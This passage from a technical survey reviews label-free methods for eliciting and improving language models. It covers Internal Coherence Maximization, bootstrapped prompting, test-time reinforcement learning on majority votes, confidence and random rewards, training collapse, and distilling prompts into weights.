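The search temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. With the published settings, the program has about a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step and about a 6% chance at the hundredth.

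Starting with eight labelled examples is a compromise between starting with none and labelling everything at once. With no starting examples, the model labels items almost at random. If the program starts by labelling everything, either at random or with zero-shot predictions, the search often gets stuck on bad labels. A few wrong labels at the start do much less harm, because the program can revise them later. Even when Wen and colleagues made all eight labels wrong, accuracy on the factual questions dropped only moderately.

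### How close the labels come to real ones

Wen and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 base models on the three tasks where these models had often done no better than chance when prompted, using about 2,000 to 2,600 items per task. The tasks were judging maths solutions (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and pairs of responses to a request (Alpaca). The table shows test accuracy after finetuning on each kind of label, and that of the best CCS probe.

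| Task | Labels from the dataset | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

On the first two tasks, the dataset's labels are essentially correct, and ICM came within about a point of them. On Alpaca, each training label is one person's opinion, while each test label is the majority vote of four people. ICM's 2.5-point lead there is modest, since the standard error on 933 test items is about 1.5 points.

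The kind of mistake in the labels also mattered. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as ICM's, and the model did worse with these labels than with ICM's. Mistakes that follow the model's own understanding of a task seem to harm its performance less than random ones.

The TruthfulQA result needs a large qualification because its consistency rule used the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. The rule required answers to a question to share a label if they were all true or all false, and to have different labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are among the candidate answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government. The rule forces these four to have the same label, so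 a model that recognises one as wrong automatically labels the other three correctly. GSM8K has no such label leak, so it is better evidence.

The zero-shot baselines were also slightly too low. Wen and colleagues ended their prompts with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space and got somewhat better zero-shot results. On GSM8K, the reported zero-shot score was 48%, which is worse than guessing, and ICM's recovery rate measured from that baseline is 96%.

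ICM can find only a concept that the model would infer from the task description. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and they always labeled that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. A company's own filing rules, or a codebook that uses a common word in an unusual sense, would cause the same problem. ICM would still return a consistent set of labels, but for the wrong concept.

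### Training an assistant on the labels

ICM's labels can also train a reward model, which scores responses so that reinforcement learning can proceed without an answer key. Wen and colleagues tried this with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of responses. The conversations were too long to fit together into one prompt, so they finetuned the model instead of prompting it. They split the data into groups, finetuned a copy of the model on all groups but one, used it to relabel the remaining group, and repeated this for every group.

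The reward model trained on these labels was about 79% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. That was 6% better than training on 512 of Anthropic's human labels, but worse than training on 5,000 of them. Human labels helped most on two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models were close to chance but Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed the same number of human labels. In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues reported a similar lead for a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku, 75.0% to 72.2%.

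They then used the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models to train two assistants. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The grader was another Anthropic reward model, so the scores measure agreement with that model and may not match what users would prefer. The test is still demanding, because the comparison was with labels that a leading developer uses in production.

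### A much cheaper way to get similar labels

ICM combines several ideas, and Shrivastava and colleagues tested which ones matter. The simplest is to show the model a few examples. Even with random labels, examples make the topic and answer format clear. Four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, a single one brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples.

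Random labels took GSM8K only to about 61%, however, compared with 68% for 16 correct examples. To close this gap, they used bootstrapped few-shot prompting:

1. The model labels a random set of inputs zero-shot.
2. The program builds prompts from eight of these labelled inputs, four marked "True" and four "False", and the model uses them to label a new set.
3. The program builds longer prompts from the new labels, with 32 to 128 examples, and the model labels the next inputs.

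Between rounds, the program can also enforce consistency. For each GSM8K problem, it finds the solution that the model is most confident is right. It marks that solution and any others with the same final answer "True", and the rest "False". If the model has low confidence in every solution, the program marks them all "False".

ICM recomputes the predictability of every labelled item each time it considers a change. Labelling n items therefore takes at least about n²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 items. Bootstrapping needs only a few runs per item. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Shrivastava and colleagues found that ICM took hours to label 256 items on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes. With at most 32 examples, bootstrapping took a few minutes.

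They could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code, even after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the program had finished 256 items. A user without labels would not know when to stop the program. Their comparison with ICM therefore uses the scores Wen and colleagues published, which came from slightly different prompts.

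### Prompt examples or training data

The model's labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as finetuning data, and Shrivastava and colleagues tried both. For finetuning, they had the model label 512 items, trained it on those labels, and used the updated model to label the next 512. The table shows the range of recovery rates across tasks.

| Source of the labels | Used in a prompt | Used for finetuning |
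|---|---|---|
| Random labels, or predictions made from prompts with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first column compares results with those from correct labels in a prompt, and the second with those from finetuning on correct labels. The finetuning target can be much higher. On GSM8K, 16 correct examples in a prompt gave about 68%, while Wen and colleagues' model reached 77.0% after finetuning on ICM labels. The prompts differed, so the nine-point gap is approximate, but it suggests that finetuning on a model's own labels can beat prompting with correct ones. On both Alpaca and GSM8K, even finetuning on zero-shot predictions came close to finetuning on the dataset's labels, once the program had made the predictions consistent.

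Consistency is a large part of this, and checking it requires several candidate answers to the same question. For a training set, the model can write as many solutions as needed. A user who later has a single answer to judge cannot check it this way, but a finetuned model keeps some of the benefit.

These near-ties hold only for small training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca offer more than ten times as many labelled items as Wen and colleagues used, and when Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points. Self-made labels usually brought no gain, and in some runs accuracy collapsed to 50–55%. Labelling everything once before training prevented the collapse, but the extra data still did not help. A model probably learns little from 2,000 correct labels beyond what the task is, which it can work out without them, but learns something new from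 30,000. Nobody has yet tested ICM on a training set that large.

### Three harder conditions

The benchmarks in these studies make the task easier than it would often be in practice. Correct and incorrect items are about equally common, every question has an answer, and no feature of the text stands out more than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested prompts, including bootstrapped ones, and probes, including CCS and PCA, but not finetuning or ICM itself. They also tested a probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would carry over to the harder tasks.

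One experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, with a distracting remark that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how strongly the model responds to the distracting feature, which a user cannot easily predict.

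Stating the task clearly did not solve the problem. One dataset contained political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. Some methods assume an even split between labels, so they can go wrong when one label is rare, as batch calibration can. CCS should have particular trouble when every training item has the same correct label. If all the solutions are wrong, every version that calls its solution true is a false statement, so subtracting the average of those versions should remove information about truth as well as about the final word. Yet when Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA probes only on wrong GSM8K solutions, the probes did at least as well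 as with balanced data, though they did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. Canavan and colleagues do not explain the difference, and someone with unlabelled data would not know which case applied.

For the third condition, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle of its scale. The researchers measured this with

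relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores, mixed equally)

Relative confidence is 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but every method that lacked correct labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. Even at 60%, if the two averages are equal, the opinions' scores are 82% as spread out as the maths scores. Canavan and colleagues report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their March 2026 summary of the work, that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the probes had only learned to tell maths from politics.

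One possible remedy is to combine 128 or 256 probes in an ensemble, in the hope that some of them track the right feature. On the political statements, an ensemble of PCA probes was the only method that tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning. But when the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, the same kind of ensemble tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this mistake, and it had failed on the political statements. Combining CCS with the probe trained on the easier task helped only in some cases.

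All these failures produce confident, consistent labels, so they are hard to detect from the labels alone. A user can remove or reverse a suspicious feature, such as the professor's remark, and count how many labels change. The user can also check whether the labels correlate with something simple like length, topic or political slant, though neither check replaces a small labelled test.

### A theory of coherence

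Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a paper from January 2026, offer an explanation of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ as the logarithm of their joint probability, with the model seeing its earlier answers as it gives each new one:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but each answer depends on all the others, including later ones. Bootstrapping approximates sampling from the distribution that χ defines, but less accurately when the aim is to find only the most coherent answers.

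The most coherent set of answers can differ from the answers a model would choose one at a time. In one of their examples, a person is asked which sauce goes with burgers and which with fries. Mayonnaise has a 30% probability for each food and two other sauces have 35% each, so mayonnaise is the least likely choice for either food alone. But people who put it on one always put it on the other, so mayonnaise for both has a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for each of the four combinations without mayonnaise.

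Up to rounding, −χ is also the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's probabilities. Coherent answers are therefore compressible ones, and preferring them is a form of regularisation, the standard practice of penalising complicated solutions so that a learner does not fit noise. If N of the inputs have correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on all inputs differs from accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

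√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 labels and δ = 5%, this comes to 15 points for a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe and 45 points for one that takes 200. More coherent answers have a tighter guarantee, but even that guarantee is loose and requires labels.

Qiu and colleagues then ask which model should supply the probabilities. They prove that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's distribution is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They take this as an argument for using a pretrained model. The proof applies only to extremely unlucky outcomes. For a set of answers that takes 20 bits, δ has to be far smaller than one in a million. They also say that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method.

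The justification for fully label-free use is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. Pretraining has already exposed the model to something like labelled examples, so maximising coherence under that model may amount to fitting those examples with regularisation. The definition of coherence assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability. This is true of ideal Bayesian reasoning, but only approximately true of a language model that processes a prompt from beginning to end.

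The theory is most useful for identifying the risk. Labels based on Alice's opinions or on the political leanings of a set of statements can also be coherent and compressible. If such a pattern is more natural to the model than the intended one, a better search for coherence will find the wrong labels more reliably. A user without labels does not know whether the model's expectations are close enough to the truth on a given task.

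In a small test, Qiu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answer 100 GSM8K problems and then revise its answers for 40 rounds, using its other current answers as examples. Over 100 repetitions, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and on separate problems it rose from about 30% to 40%. In preliminary runs, revising only from the latest answers sometimes made the model collapse into a narrow set of poor answers, so they used the original prompt for half of the revisions. The model's developer reports 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so some of the gain may have come from making up for a weak starting prompt.

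## Training a model on its own answers

Internal Coherence Maximization and bootstrapping assign labels from a short list such as "True" and "False". A mathematics problem can have any number as its answer, so there is no such list. A developer without an answer key can still train the model by treating its most common answer as correct or by rewarding it for being confident.

### Rewarding agreement with the vote

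Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning because it trains the model on the same problems it has to answer:

1. The model writes 64 responses to each unlabelled problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each response gets a reward of one if its answer matches the pseudo-label and zero if it doesn't.
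4. GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the responses, and the updated model starts again from step 1.

Suppose that a group has eight responses, of which five give the answer 12 and three give something else. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484, so GRPO's scores are

agreeing: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77

disagreeing: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

The update therefore favours the answer 12 whether or not it is correct. If the right answer is 15 and one response gave it, that response gets a score of −1.29. Once all eight responses agree, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from the problem.

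The table shows the percentage of correct single responses before and after training. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

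When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers to MATH-500, it improved almost as much as when they trained it on the same problems with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it had not just memorised answers.

Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on these problems rose by 45.4 points to 71.2%, compared with a gain of 16.8 points on the hardest. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing to finish or present its answers properly, and any training that fixes this will produce a large gain.

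### Whether the trained model beats the vote

A user could take a vote over the original model's responses instead of training it, so the trained model needs to beat that vote or match it with less compute. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored, on average, over 20 points higher on AMC than a 16-response vote by the original model. A single response from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat the original model's 64-response vote on every benchmark in the comparison.

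A newer experiment shows a smaller effect. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to train Qwen3-1.7B on the HMMT 2026 competition. The model's accuracy with a single response rose to about what the original model achieved by voting over 12 responses. Voting accuracy also rose, so voting still helped after training.

It is not obvious how a model could ever do better than the votes it learns from. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the training does to a single problem. If a share p of the responses gives the majority answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model, the best possible update changes the share to

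p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer's share rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move the share only part of the way toward these values. He et al. proved that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its share, the model ends up giving that answer every time. Its accuracy on the training problems then equals that of the original majority vote.

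To beat the original vote, training must therefore change the majority answer on some problems. Training on a single problem seems to rarely change the majority answer to that problem. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for confidence, and its most probable answer switched between right and wrong on only three. But training on one problem can change the answers to others. When they trained the model separately on six problems for which its highest-reward response was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed.

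Better formatting could have the same effect, since a habit of finishing the answer helps on every problem. The original vote is also easier to beat when many responses end before giving an answer. The 20-point lead over the vote may therefore be specific to models that start with these formatting faults. For a model that already presents its answers well, it is safer to expect training to make a single response about as accurate as the vote. That is still useful to someone with many similar questions, because one response then replaces a dozen or more.

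### When the majority is wrong

Zuo and colleagues noticed that wrong pseudo-labels often lead to correct rewards. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly received a reward of zero.

The 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose all eight responses are wrong and only two agree. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO gives the two agreeing responses +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each. The positive scores, which always match the negative scores in total size, all go to a wrong answer.

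*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that among 64 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while answers of middling frequency could be either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes majority votes that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong from those that are wrong because a small sample missed that answer.

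Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during this kind of training. Three models tested on two benchmarks got steadily worse on 21.6% of the problems, all of which they could initially solve at least sometimes, and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch. The decline was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which got worse on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

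Llama's average score on MATH-500 nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the model became more reliable on problems it already tended to get right. The two categories are also not exact opposites, since going from 30% to 100% correct on a problem is an improvement but does not count as learning from scratch. A rising average can hide a lot of damage, but these figures do not show that the training did more harm than good.

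On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer often won the vote early in training but almost never did by the last third. Lin and colleagues therefore tried to protect minority answers. Their version reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once the votes on a disputed problem have become one-sided. It raised the average score on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an external tool to check responses before the vote, so that a wrong answer can lose even when it is the most common.

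### Rewards for confidence

Unlike a vote, a reward based on the model's own probabilities also works for proofs and essays, at least in principle. Several methods from 2025, including RENT and EM-RL, reward low entropy. The entropy of the next-token distribution is

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95% and the other 5%. When the reward is minus the average entropy over the response, the model gets a higher reward for being less uncertain. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, whose only reward is a similar measure called self-certainty. Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token distribution and one that makes every token equally likely. Intuitor matched GRPO with an answer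 key on mathematics and sometimes did better on programming and following instructions.

He et al. compared five such rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training lasted longest with self-certainty and majority voting. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short answers, as happened with Power-RLOO. Rewarding low entropy produced repetition. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats itself for another 100 tokens at 0.02, the average falls to 0.26 and the reward improves, although the solution is no better.

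### Random rewards

A model that improves despite many wrong pseudo-labels may not be learning from the rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. GRPO training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

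Random rewards should raise a response's probability as often as they lower it, but Shao and colleagues argue that a part of GRPO called clipping upsets this balance. Clipping limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so clipping restrains only decreases for that token. Over many random updates, tokens that the model already strongly favors become more likely.

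One such habit in Qwen's mathematics models is reasoning by writing computer code, which is associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the frequency of code reasoning rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. If a model has no useful habit of this kind, the training has nothing to amplify. But code reasoning cannot fully explain why spurious rewards help, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code.

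Chandak and colleagues criticised *Spurious Rewards* for using a starting score that was too low. The low starting score and contamination may both have inflated Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids contamination by using newly generated arithmetic problems. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after mid-training had begun. Both trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The difference must therefore come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

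Results varied widely between runs. Using responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Nobody could identify the best run without labels, so the average is more useful to a user.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model therefore seems to have learned to apply a way of working triggered by the instruction, even when the questions were meaningless.

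This makes random rewards a useful control. If a label-free method does no better than random rewards with the same model, prompt and number of steps, its pseudo-labels are probably contributing nothing.

### Collapse during long training

He and colleagues found that training on the vote at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Later the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. They varied the temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of responses across their five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the 17,000 problems.

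Wrong pseudo-labels seem to cause the sharp drop in performance that can occur when a model trains on its own answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the pseudo-labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped. When the researchers used an answer key to remove the wrong ones, training remained stable.

He and colleagues found that their model did not collapse over 600 steps of training on 32 or 128 problems, but did with 512 or more. In one test, the model improved on AIME 2024 and AMC even though they had chosen 32 training problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few answers, even wrong ones, without changing much in general. After 600 steps, the model's output had drifted about half as far from the original model's with 32 problems as with 512.

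Training on a small set does not always prevent collapse. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B lost accuracy on the small AMC set after it settled on wrong answers. The risk of collapse also depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' tests on the large set, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200, while a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse during training. They propose using the time to collapse to predict, with little compute, which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. They call this test label-free, but it requires an answer key because they define collapse by comparing the rewards with correct ones.

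A user can monitor several things without labels, but each can also change when training is going well:

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all responses to a problem agree | The model has settled on the right answer |
| Entropy falls quickly | The model has become more certain for good reason |
| The majority answers suddenly stop changing between steps | The correct answers have won |
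| Responses become much shorter | The model has stopped adding useless text |

The third sign is Lin and colleagues' flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. In their experiments it rose early in training, then collapsed before accuracy visibly fell, so it gives some advance warning. Shorter responses are an especially ambiguous sign, because Zuo and colleagues' models wrote far less after training and were more accurate. Agreement that rises while accuracy falls is the clearest sign of trouble, but measuring accuracy requires labels. A developer should therefore keep a few hundred labelled problems out of the training set, test the model on them regularly and save earlier versions of the weights.

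Agents, which act over many steps, can have the same problem within a single task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained agents every five steps on recent text from the task in progress. When an agent got stuck, it kept producing similar text and training on it, which reinforced the behaviour that had got it stuck. In failed attempts, repetition rose early and stayed high, which a program can detect without labels. Giving repeated phrases less weight in training helped. On simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 50.7% of the time without training, 53.1% with plain training on its own messages and 55.7% with the reduced weights. The standard errors were about one to two percentage points.

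### Distilling a prompt or a vote into the weights

Training can also make an existing gain cheaper to use. If a long prompt improves a model's answers, a developer can train the model to answer as if the prompt were there. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described this in 2021 as context distillation. A frozen copy of the model sees the prompt and acts as the teacher, while the student sees only the input x. For each token, training minimises

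KL( p(next token | prompt, x, text so far; old weights) ‖ p(next token | x, text so far; new weights) )

This KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The teacher's full probabilities give the student more information than a single pseudo-label. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two tokens, the student learns to assign the same probabilities. No step needs correct answers, but the student also learns any mistakes that the prompt causes.

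A developer can distil a majority vote by finetuning the model on its own responses that agree with the majority. Zuo and colleagues note that the original vote limits how well this older approach can work, because the labels do not improve as the model does.

In on-policy self-distillation, a recent variant, the student writes a response and the teacher scores every token using extra information, usually the correct answer. Without labels, the teacher could use the majority answer instead, but a wrong one would mislead the student at every token. TTPO, a method by Wang, Lu and colleagues, limits this risk by distilling the teacher into responses that agree with the majority answer and using GRPO's negative scores to make the others less probable.

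Even when the majority answer is wrong, the responses that the method penalises are usually wrong too. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-1.7B's majority answer was wrong for about 85% of the problems, but about 79% of the responses that disagreed with a wrong majority were also wrong. The method also penalised the remaining 21%, which were correct.

The table compares TTPO with two methods that use correct answers, all trained on the same problems. It shows average accuracy on five recent mathematics competitions.

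| Model | Start | GRPO, correct answers | Self-distillation, correct answers | TTPO, majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.6 | 35.7 | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

TTPO's lead over self-distillation is less than a point, and the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest test score for each method, a choice that requires labels. After training without labels directly on three of the competitions, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 38.0% to 45.2% with TTPO and to 40.2% with Zuo and colleagues' method.

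When Qwen3-1.7B trained on AIME 2026 with TTPO, majority answers even beat correct ones as labels. The problems were so hard that the correct answers gave the method too little to learn from, so this result does not mean that wrong labels are better in general. If only one of 64 responses is correct, there is almost nothing to distil, and GRPO gives each of the other 63 a score of only −0.13. If 16 responses share a majority answer, the other 48 get −0.58 each.

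Showing the teacher the majority answer also made little difference to the student's score. Qwen3 models can answer directly or think at length first, and in these experiments the student answered directly while the teacher had thinking switched on. Training on the larger set raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2026 from 37.8% to 46.5% when the teacher had seen the majority answer, and to 45.8% when it had seen no answer. Most of what the student learned therefore seems to have come from the teacher's thinking, although the vote still decided which responses to distil.

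The scores with thinking switched off support this. TTPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 9.5% to 34.7%, close to the 34.6% that the original model scored with thinking on. It raised Qwen3-8B's average from 20.3% to 56.7%, compared with 58.6% for the original model with thinking on. A user could therefore get about the same accuracy by switching thinking on instead of training the model. The training saves computation only if the trained model's responses are shorter than the original model's thinking.

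### Keeping the lessons in the prompt

Many commercial models do not let users change the weights. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, use votes to write advice for the prompt instead. For each new question, their program

1. finds earlier rules that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt,
2. has the model answer the question, and this is the answer the user receives,
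3. has the model reword the question in four ways and answer each version,
4. takes a vote and picks the most confident response from the majority and from the minority, and
5. has the model compare the two and write one rule about what to do and one about what to avoid.

One problem is to find how many slices of pizza Henry and three friends can each have. The resulting rules are to count everyone who shares the food and not to divide by the number of friends alone. If all five answers differ, the program writes no rules.

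The prompt method raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5% on GSM8K and from 49.2% to 54.0% on MATH-500. It averaged 44.9% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best of four methods that update weights. Those four did not include Zuo and colleagues' method, which raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 15.1 points in their own experiments. The prompts and settings differed, but the larger gain suggests that changing the weights can improve accuracy considerably more. Zuo and colleagues' method also takes far more computation. They went over MATH-500 ten times, generating 64 responses per problem each time, whereas the prompt method answers each question as it arrives and takes about twice as long as a single call.

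The specific lessons may matter less than they seem to. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the relevant rules with randomly chosen ones, accuracy on GSM8K only fell from 87.5% to 87.4%, so general advice about solving word problems worked just as well on that benchmark. Relevant rules did help on open-ended finance questions. The main comparison also leaves out a plain vote over the same five responses, which might have brought a similar gain on the mathematics problems without any rules.

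This method can also fail when the majority answer is wrong, because the program then writes a rule that favours the mistake. But a person can read the rules and delete a bad one, which is much harder to do with a change to the weights.

Examples in the prompt can also be combined with training. In *CG-TTRL*, Hosseini, Bohdal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on their own votes while adding worked solutions of similar problems to the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct averaged 48.9% on five benchmarks before training, 56.4% after training on votes alone, and 58.4% after training with the examples as well. The examples alone helped less than training alone. Because the examples contained correct answers, the combined method needs some labeled data.

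## Putting material in the prompt or training on it

The methods covered so far work best when the model already has the knowledge and skills a task requires. Often it doesn't, for example because the task depends on recent events, a contract of several hundred pages or a company's own inspection procedure. In such cases, the user often has text that contains the missing information, though not the answers to the questions the model will face. The user can put this text in the prompt or finetune the model on it, and neither requires labels.

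### Facts the model has never seen

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They supplied invented facts either in the prompt or as finetuning data, then asked about things that followed from the facts but were not stated. A program compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

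One test used 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities from an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the model one of these celebrities' descriptions and asked it to choose the right name from four. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After finetuning on the dataset instead, its accuracy was close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also included celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the finetuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce after a description.

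The prompt's advantage was smaller on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the test asked for the reverse statement. The nonsense words themselves may have been a problem, since accuracy with the material in the prompt fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with invented words.

A third dataset had 69 syllogisms. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply "All troff are yomp". The model had to choose among six statements about the two terms that did not appear together in a premise. Finetuning brought it above chance, possibly because word association is enough for some syllogisms, but putting the premises in the prompt worked much better.

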